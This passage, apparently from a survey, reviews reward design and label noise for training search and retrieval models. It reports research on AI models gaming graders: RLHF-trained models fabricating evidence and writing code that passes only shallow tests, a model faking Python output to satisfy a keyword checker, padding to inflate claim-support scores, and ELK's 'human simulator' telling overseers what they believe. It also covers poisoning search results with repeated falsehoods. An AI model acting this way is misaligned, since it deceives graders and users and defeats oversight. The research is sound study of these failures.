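*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models that can look for better passages when the ones they have retrieved seem unreliable. The model reasons in writing, and when it writes a query between two markers, the system runs the search and inserts the results. The model can then search again or answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *ReSearch* (2025) appeared in the same month and use similar rewards. All three methods need only questions with answers, not examples of good searches.

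Search-R1 leaves the retrieved text out of the training calculation, so the weights change only in response to what the model wrote. This avoids the problem with training directly on documents, where every training step on the travel guide makes "1913" more probable.

Suppose the model attempts the library question four times. In three attempts, it stops at the travel guide and answers "1913". In the fourth, it searches for council records, finds the archive and answers "1931". With the group scoring used earlier, the fourth attempt scores 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the fourth attempt more likely, including the query about council records. From training on questions about many buildings, the model could learn to look for such records as well as to prefer them.

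Training on answers labelled correct and incorrect can teach a model to judge passages only if some training questions retrieve passages that conflict, and the answer labelled correct is the one in the better source. Jin and colleagues' model searched a copy of Wikipedia, where two passages presumably rarely give different answers to the same question. In such a collection, the first passage that states an answer is usually right, so a model loses little accuracy by stopping there.

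A correct answer also gets the same reward whether it came from good research, memory or luck. If the model read only the travel guide and then guessed "1931", it would still get 1 point, and training would reinforce the poor search before the guess.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, tried to measure how often this sort of thing happens. They had another language model check whether the reasoning of search-trained models depended on the retrieved text. Search-R1's reasoning did not in 16.0% of cases. In their own method, the model writes down what it remembers about each query in a separate context, so that its earlier reasoning can't influence what it writes. It then receives these notes alongside the search results and must declare which of the two its answer relies on. Answers that match the declared source earn an extra reward. The rate of unsupported reasoning fell to about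 4%, and average accuracy on seven test sets was 41.4%, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1. But an answer of "1913" would pass the matching check if the model declared the travel guide as its source.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined individual reasoning steps in *Beyond Correctness*. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, Search-R1's reasoning after a search made proper use of the results only 56% of the time. A small reward for proper use raised the average rate across seven test sets from 61% to 70%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the reward applied from the start of training, proper use reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%. Some of the gain in that version evidently came from satisfying the checker rather than from using the results better.

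### Search results that repeat a falsehood

The blog that copied the travel guide is a small example of a common problem on the web, where one claim may appear on dozens of pages while the record that could settle it appears once. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how search-trained models handle this problem, using questions from HotpotQA and a similar set, MuSiQue. Each question had an identified Wikipedia passage that gave the answer. The researchers added one to eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million passages and left the Wikipedia passage in place.

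The study measured the share of questions that a model had answered correctly before the copies appeared and then answered with the false claim. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the share was 42% with one copy and 59% with eight. For Search-R1, which started from a model of the same size, it was 46% and 69%.

The copies seem to work mainly by keeping the models from retrieving the original passage. They filled the top search results, and the models stopped searching once they had read an answer. With eight copies, the models switched to the false claim 25–34% of the time on questions where they retrieved the original passage, against 70–85% where they did not. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the questions on which a model finds the right passage may be easier in other respects. Even so, a filter that discards suspicious passages can't recover the original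 if the model never retrieved it.

Yang and colleagues then trained models on altered collections for which they knew the right response. Copies of a false claim, the true claim or the original passage don't change the right answer. If the original passage is missing, the model should abstain. The true and false claims differ only in the answer, which is roughly the control that RbFT lacks. In the final test sets, a simple classifier using only the words could still rank a false claim above a true one 60–68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

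A larger model first wrote successful searches using hints about which articles to look for, and the smaller model learned to reproduce those searches without the hints. The smaller model was then trained with reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1 point if the model had found the original passage and 0.25 if it hadn't. Abstaining earned 1 point if the passage was missing and 0 otherwise, and a wrong answer lost 0.1. The model also earned a bonus for finding the right articles, whatever its final answer.

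The penalty is small. If the model has found the original passage, answering has a positive expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If it hasn't, and the passage is still in the collection, the threshold is 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. The scheme therefore sensibly requires more confidence from a model that has read only copies.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Switched to the false claim, 1 copy | Switched, 8 copies | Found the original passage, 8 copies | Correct, 8 copies | Abstained when the passage was missing |
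|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Rewarded only for exact answers | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards make models follow repeated claims more, but the results in the middle row are mixed. Rewarding exact answers made the model more likely to switch when there were eight copies but less likely when there was one, and it found the original passage more often. The model also almost stopped abstaining, as expected when rewards depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong.

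EchoSpec did much better in relative terms, but with eight copies, five in six of its answers were still wrong or missing. The trained model also abstained on 27.8% of questions when the passage was available, so removing the passage changed the abstention rate by only about ten percentage points. Without the demonstrations, the model trained with rewards still switched to the false claim 69.4% of the time, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally.

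In another type of altered collection, the researchers edited the original passage to give the false answer, then rewarded the model for giving that answer. This training teaches the model to find the passage that the designers treat as authoritative and repeat its answer. For the library, that would mean a model that follows the archive even when the archive is wrong.

### Rewards for agreement, citation and refusal

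Other methods reward a model directly for relying on its passages. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, compare how probable the model finds its own answer y with and without the passage that supports it most:

E(y) = log p(y | question, all passages) − log p(y | question, all passages except d*).

Here d* is the supporting passage whose removal lowers the probability most. People have already marked the supporting passages in the training data. The reward is E divided by the square root of the answer's length if E is above a threshold, and zero otherwise.

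Suppose the travel guide is the only passage about the library and is marked "supporting". The model gives "1913" a probability of 0.6 with the guide and 0.05 without it. Then E is log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, and the false date gets a high reward. The guide makes "1931" less probable, so the true date gets no reward. Tan and colleagues call answers like "1913" "faithfully wrong", and they acknowledge that their method may penalise a model for a true answer that contradicts a false passage.

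The proposed remedy is to multiply the reward by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it isn't. The false date then earns no reward, but the true date still earns none either, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, reward correct answers, suitable citations and refusals. They call a question answerable only if the supplied passages contain the reference answer. For any other question, the sole reward, apart from points for formatting, is for refusing. With nothing but the travel guide in the context and a reference answer of 1931, the four schemes compare as follows:

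| Answer | Final answer only | Agreement with the passage | Agreement × correctness | Citation and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1913" | 0 | about 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "1931" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | up to 1 |

Rewarding refusal looks best in the library example, since the model could only guess 1931. If the question were about a famous building, the same reward would teach the model to withhold a date it knows. Some users of a legal or medical system might want the model to behave that way.

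When all three library passages are in the context, the question becomes answerable, and under Sim and colleagues' rules any attempt to answer it earns 0.5 points for not refusing. "1931" with a citation of the archive earns 1.5 in total. The false date, "1913", earns 0.5, and so does "1931" with a citation of the travel guide. A refusal earns 0, so a model that can't tell which source is right scores higher by repeating the travel guide's date than by saying it doesn't know.

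If all three passages are present and people have marked the archive as the supporting one, CTRL-RAG's reward favours 1931. This is because removing the archive would make "1931" much less probable and "1913" more probable. The result depends on people's choice of source, which the reward then trains the model to follow.

On the researchers' own tests, these rewards worked as intended. Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model that reasons before answering. Its average accuracy was 83.6% with rewards for correct answers alone, 83.8% with rewards for agreement alone, and 85.0% with the two multiplied. After training, a larger model scored 83.8% with documents and 27.9% without. Its accuracy without documents had hardly changed, so it had become better at reading and had not stored many new facts. Sim and colleagues had more mixed results. Most models got better at refusing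 unanswerable questions, but one version of Llama 3.1 went from answering almost nothing to answering everything.

Some later work combines the two kinds of reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds points for well-cited reasoning only when the final answer is right. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that outcome rewards don't explicitly assess whether sources are independent or how a model resolved a conflict between them, and offers a reward model that judges both. Such a reward could in principle penalise a model for counting the travel guide and the blog as independent sources.

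### Separate labels for support and correctness

A single label of "incorrect" doesn't identify the mistake. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks when the novel *1984* was written. The retrieved passage gives its publication date as 1949, and the model answers that George Orwell wrote it that year, but he wrote it in 1948. A model trained only on the label "incorrect" might learn to treat the passage as false. The passage was true, but the model mistook the date of publication for the date of writing.

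Ma and colleagues therefore collected two labels for each sentence of an answer. They took 2,133 real queries from Tencent's search engine in China, with 8,648 answers containing 93,322 sentences. Annotators first marked whether the retrieved documents supported each sentence. A different annotator then saw that label and decided whether the sentence was true. This second annotator could search the web and consult reference works or specialist databases, and wrote a short reason for the verdict.

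This produced real examples of the four cases from the start of the library discussion. One answer repeated a document's statement that Chinese e-commerce law requires a seller who fails to deliver to pay three to ten times the price. The document supported the answer, but the law sets no such multiple. Another answer said that 100 grams of ham sausage contains about 212 kilocalories. No document mentioned this figure, but the annotator accepted it as correct.

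The researchers used these labels to train a reward model with 32 billion weights. For each sentence in an answer, the model predicts whether the documents support the sentence, then generates a reason, and then predicts whether the sentence is correct. The researchers compared it with a model trained to give a whole answer one score and another trained only to predict whether each sentence was correct.

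About 87% of the sentences were correct, so the main measure was how well each model found the incorrect ones. The F1 score combines the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect with the share of incorrect sentences that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Found the worst answer to a query |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
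| Correctness of each sentence | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Support and correctness, no written reason | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| Support, reason, correctness | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Separating the labels helped only a little. About 12% of the test sentences were incorrect, so a program that flagged every sentence would score about 0.22. A judge that scored 0.345 and flagged as many sentences as there were errors would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of its flags. Checking facts in everyday answers is hard, and the reward model did not have the searches and databases that the second annotator used.

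When the reward depended only on correctness, reinforcement learning made the judge worse on both measures than it had been after imitation alone. Adding a reward for judging support correctly improved its choice of the worst answer but still left it worse at finding incorrect sentences. It improved on both measures only after Ma and colleagues added an extra reward for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. A likely reason is the imbalance in the data. A judge that calls everything correct is right 87% of the time, so a plain reward for accuracy does little to train it to find errors. Ma and colleagues also suggest that the task leaves little room for finding new ways of reasoning, which is where reinforcement learning usually helps.

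The judge was then used to train a model that writes answers. On 94 difficult queries, the number of answers without any error rose from 48 to 50 with the judge alone, and to 59 when a second reward model also scored how useful the answers were. On 100 questions from CRUD, a Chinese question set with its own documents, error-free answers rose from 66 to 84 with the judge alone and to 86 with both. With the judge alone, the average share of correct sentences on CRUD fell slightly, from 90.8% to 89.5%, so the answers that still had errors must have had a larger share of incorrect sentences on average than those before training.

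### Testing for a skill that transfers

A model that has learned to weigh evidence should be able to do so on subjects and with sources that were not in its training. To test this convincingly, researchers might train a model on passages that disagree about buildings, then test it on medicine or law, using publications it had not seen in training. The false passages should contain mistakes that people really made, such as misprints, outdated facts or rumours, rather than errors generated by a program. The less reputable source should sometimes be right, because otherwise a model could pass by always choosing the most official-looking page. The same model without this training would need to be tested on the same passages for comparison.

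None of these papers runs the whole test. Tu and colleagues used new test questions but drew them from the same three question sets as in training, with the same kinds of manufactured defect. Yalavarthi tested Corrective RAG's judge on a new subject, science, where it rarely reached a verdict. Sim and colleagues tested their models on ExpertQA, a question set outside the training data. For a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, an overall score for correctness, citation and refusal rose from 42 to 53. This shows that some of the training carried over, though the test wasn't designed to include false passages.

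EchoSpec tested its trained model on false claims written by two language models, and with two search programs the model had not used before. With eight copies of a false claim, the model switched to that claim 29% of the time with one new search program and 25% with the other, about the same as with the familiar one. But all the false claims were manufactured, and the passages came without publisher information. The model could therefore learn to look for the original passage behind the copies, but not that one publisher is more reliable than another. Yang and colleagues note that the live web also contains compromised sources and pages built to rank highly, which they did not test.

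Ma and colleagues come closest to testing a judge on natural falsehoods, because their queries and documents came from a working search engine and nobody planted the errors. They held back some queries for testing and also used the finished judge on a second set of documents, although the answering model had trained on that set. But their scores combine two kinds of incorrect sentence, those that no document supported and those that repeated a document's mistake. Only the second kind resembles the travel guide's 1913. They could use their labels to score the judge on those sentences separately, but they don't report that score.

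## Where the labels come from and what wrong labels teach

In the library example, training rewards "1931" because somebody found out when the library opened. A real training set needs thousands of such decisions, too many for people to research each one in sources like council minutes. Developers therefore use less laborious ways of deciding which answers are correct, and the model learns the mistakes in the resulting labels.

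### Who or what decides

| Source of the label | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Almost nothing once the key exists | Questions with one short answer | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Expert annotator | Minutes or hours of paid work per answer | Almost anything, in small quantities | Misses mistakes when short of time |
| Model judge | A little computing | Almost anything | Accepts plausible wrong answers |
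| Check against documents | A search and a model judge | Claims that the documents discuss | Repeats the documents' mistakes |

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of labelling errors. When a program compares answers to mathematics problems with a key, at least 99% of the answers it accepts are correct, but it rejects 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, it rejects 42–65% of correct answers. Differences in notation or formatting cause many of these rejections.

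The answer key can also be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked 600 examples from a widely used collection that pairs questions with database queries. They found errors in 372 (62%).

Experts can judge long answers that have no answer key, as the annotators with web access did for Ma and colleagues' sentence labels. Hurrying them saves money but makes the labels much worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a long story and paid them $1.50 to $3 per judgement. Even before the model received the training the experiment tested, these people misjudged more than 40% of its answers, compared with about half for random guessing.

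Model judges are even cheaper, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges approve a response that is just a colon. Adding judges helps less than expected because they make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes.

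A model judging answers can do better when it has evidence to check them against. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) had a model compare answers with reference texts, then used its verdicts to train a hallucination detector, with no manual annotation. They note that detectors which look for signs of uncertainty in a model miss errors copied from the retrieved text.

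### Using web pages as the grader

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses retrieval to produce the labels. The model answers from its weights, and retrieved pages serve only to grade the answer during training.

The researchers took prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. For each prompt, they searched Google using a reference response, apparently the one the chatbot had given, and saved up to ten pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. In training, the system selects the eight most relevant extracts from the saved pages, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against them. The reward is 0 if this verifier finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

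The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. VeriScore, the graded alternative, splits a response into claims and rewards the share that the pages support. The last column is from AlpacaEval, in which a model judges the overall quality of the responses.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
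| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

(The paper's introduction gives a fall from 76.2% to 45.8% for long answers, but those figures are for biographies alone.)

In biographies, the trained model made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0. It had mostly stopped making false claims, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, it had learned to abstain, and did so on 27.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions, about half as often as on the obscure subjects mentioned earlier. When the researchers told it to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had learned from the labels when to hold back, but not many new facts.

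A second term in the training objective stops the model from always abstaining by penalising it for moving away from its original probabilities. When the researchers weakened that penalty, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers.

The graded reward was easier to exploit. Models raised their share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts or by retreating to safe generalities. Neither turning the VeriScore into a pass or fail at 0.5 nor asking the verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 solved the problem. The advantage therefore seems to come from both judging the whole response for contradictions and using only two reward values.

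But the system still has to decide whom to trust. It now does so when it labels answers in training instead of when a user asks a question. The library's rewards depend entirely on which pages the search has saved:

| What the saved pages give | "1931" | "1913" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the archive's date | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the date in the travel guide and the blog | 0 | 1 | 1 |
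| Both dates | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No opening date | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The third row assumes that the verifier follows its instructions literally.) In the second row, training teaches the wrong year and marks the right one as an error. In the last row, every answer passes because the instructions tell the verifier to accept information missing from the pages if nothing there contradicts it. Since all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that question and isn't penalized for inventing a year. The rule is reasonable because ten web pages leave out most true statements, and a stricter verifier would penalize the model for making them.

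The test of long answers has a similar weakness, because another model checked the claims in those answers against retrieved text. A mistake on a web page can therefore count as a fact in both the training and the test.

### Errors at random

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but each reward flips with probability e. A correct answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e, so the gap between them is

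(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, randomly flipping 10% of the rewards leaves a gap of 0.8 between their average rewards. At 40% the gap is 0.2, which still favours correct answers. At 50% the reward contains no information about which answers are correct, and above 50% training favours wrong answers.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat the general case, in which the grader rejects correct answers at one rate and accepts wrong ones at another. The gap is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, or about 0.50 for the mathematics judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They predict that training with a positive gap reaches the same final accuracy as training with perfect labels, but more slowly, and that a negative gap drives accuracy towards zero. When they trained a small model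 to write Python programs, learning reversed at about the predicted point.

Training runs end, so slower learning can mean a worse model. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards on only 30% of questions were flipped, which the formula doesn't predict.

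Errors also average out only if they change from one attempt to the next. If the answer key wrongly dates a building to 1913, the correct answer, 1931, earns 0 on every attempt, and the model may memorise the wrong date. Unrelated mistakes across thousands of buildings could still largely cancel out in what the model learns about judging sources. Random errors are therefore much less harmful when labels teach a general skill than when they teach individual facts.

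### Errors with a pattern

Suppose the travel guide is wrong about 10% of buildings and the archive is always right. One model always follows the archive, and another always follows the guide. Compare two sets of labels that are each 90% accurate:

| Source of the 10% label error | Average reward for following the archive | Average reward for following the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0.90 | 0.82 |
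| The graders copied the guide | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the labelling errors are random, training favours the archive. If the graders took their dates from the guide, training favours the guide, and the model learns the graders' misconception as it would learn a skill. The overall accuracy of the labels is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to predict the outcome.

Theory supports this for simple learners. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that for a broad class of linear models, a labeller's value depends on the part of its error that the student's learning method passes on. A less accurate labeller can therefore be a better teacher. Unlabelled data can't show which labeller is the better teacher, but a limited amount of information about the true answers can.

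Patterned errors also help explain a dispute about how much bad data harms a model. Earlier researchers reported that training a mathematics model entirely on wrong answers worked almost as well as training it on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the answers labelled wrong were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the rest was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting.

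The wrong answers came from the model being trained, so the rewards reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. Several adjustments to the training method, including some that correct for random label errors, did not help when half the labels were wrong. For the database queries, where people had made the labelling errors, training on the original labels gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

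Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built faults into a checker for decimal arithmetic. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and caught up. When it accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every answer soon earned a reward, and progress stalled.

In another experiment, the checker accepted any response containing a particular word. With a faultless checker, final accuracy was 85.6%. With "Certainly" as the word, it was 64.3%, because the model opened with "Certainly!" and gained little reward from improving its arithmetic. With "python", it was 0.6%, because the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up its output. "Python" was rare in responses at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate did little to predict this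 failure.

Model judges have systematic biases that nobody intended. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma compared responses using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that human raters who work under the same conditions can also share a bias, and that a reward model will learn it.

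### Reporting the truth or the grader's belief

The most serious version of this problem arises when a model has information that its grader lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera would show after each possible action, and chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. One such action might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the footage correctly, the system must somehow represent the theft, but a person watching would see what looks like the diamond.

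The developers therefore train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using cases where people can tell what happened. Two different ways of answering fit this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system has inferred about the room, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer.

| | Grader is right | Grader is wrong |
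|---|---|---|
| Reward for the direct translator | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the human simulator | 1 | 1 |

If the graders never make a mistake in training, the direct translator and the human simulator earn the same reward, so the labels can't determine which one the system becomes. If the graders are wrong about 5% of the cases, the direct translator earns an average reward of 0.95 and the human simulator earns 1. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not change either result.

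The human simulator gains only from mistakes it can predict. If the graders made random mistakes in 5% of cases, the simulator and a model that answers truthfully would both average 0.95. This is another reason patterned errors do more damage than random ones.

Christiano and colleagues look for any case in which a training method could fail, but don't claim this one is likely. They find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator, since the system already has the information and only needs to put it into words. The problem also can't arise unless the model has better information than the grader, so it wouldn't arise for a model with no information about the Harrow Street library. But if the model had read the archive during pretraining and its graders had read only the travel guide, the reward would favour "1913".

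One suggested remedy is for training to reward answers that vary more, because the direct translator's answers change when the diamond is gone, while the human simulator keeps saying "yes". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a system could earn that reward by adding random variation to its answers.

### Human raters after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model imitates human judgments, makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

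People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from before or after training. The 35 raters for the stories and 10 for the programs had ten minutes each time.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
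| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, the share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. The story model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

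In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute the result. They found that the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The model being trained received the story, but cut so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could measure only how convincing its arguments sounded.

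The researchers repeated the version that used chat preferences, with a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. When both models could read the whole story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the researchers withheld the information again, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. They attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, but this last run suggests that the older model, or one of their other changes, also mattered.

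The critique by Chandna and colleagues weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading. It doesn't overturn the human results, because they repeated only one of the three set-ups and none of the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the restrictions were deliberate, since real raters also work with limited information. That is true of some raters, but the original paper doesn't mention the restrictions. The two studies are compatible if a model learns to persuade when its grader can't check the answer and to be correct when the grader can.

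### Proposed remedies

The rise from 49% to 72% also supports the most obvious remedy, which is to give graders better information. This worked because the story contained the answer and the grader could read all of it. In harder cases, AI assistants could help people investigate, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough. Explaining what a model has learned in terms people understand might take far more computing than training the model did. If so, the assisted graders would still have predictable gaps in their knowledge, which a human simulator could exploit.

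In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers, even though the judges could not read the whole story. A debater in the library case might point out that the blog copied the travel guide, which a hurried grader would miss. But a debate can only bring out evidence that a debater has and the judge can assess, so if neither debater has seen the archive, the judge will probably settle on 1913.

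Another approach uses the model's own consistency instead of outside graders. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This can work where the model is usually right. But if it answers "1913" in 60% of its attempts and "1931" in 40%, training will push it towards answering "1913" every time, whether or not that is correct. Rad and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding majority answers or the model's own certainty led models to produce only a narrow range of outputs.

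Two proposals change how training uses a weak grader. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model comments on a stronger model's answers without judging them correct or incorrect. The stronger model then trains to answer as it would after reading the comments. This avoids wrong labels, but a misleading comment can still do harm. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) includes a description of the grader in the training prompts and replaces it with a description of an ideal grader when the model is in use. Its success depends on how well the developers can describe their graders' faults.

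A more practical compromise is to use the expensive labels to check the cheap ones. *ABC-Align* (2026) combines human preferences for between 1% and 10% of the examples with a model's preferences for the rest, using the human sample to control the bias in the model's labels. For the library system, someone might check the council's records for one building in twenty and find that the cheap labels follow the travel guide. But the correction depends on the quality of the human labels. If the person checking relies on the same guide, the two sets of labels will agree and the error will remain.
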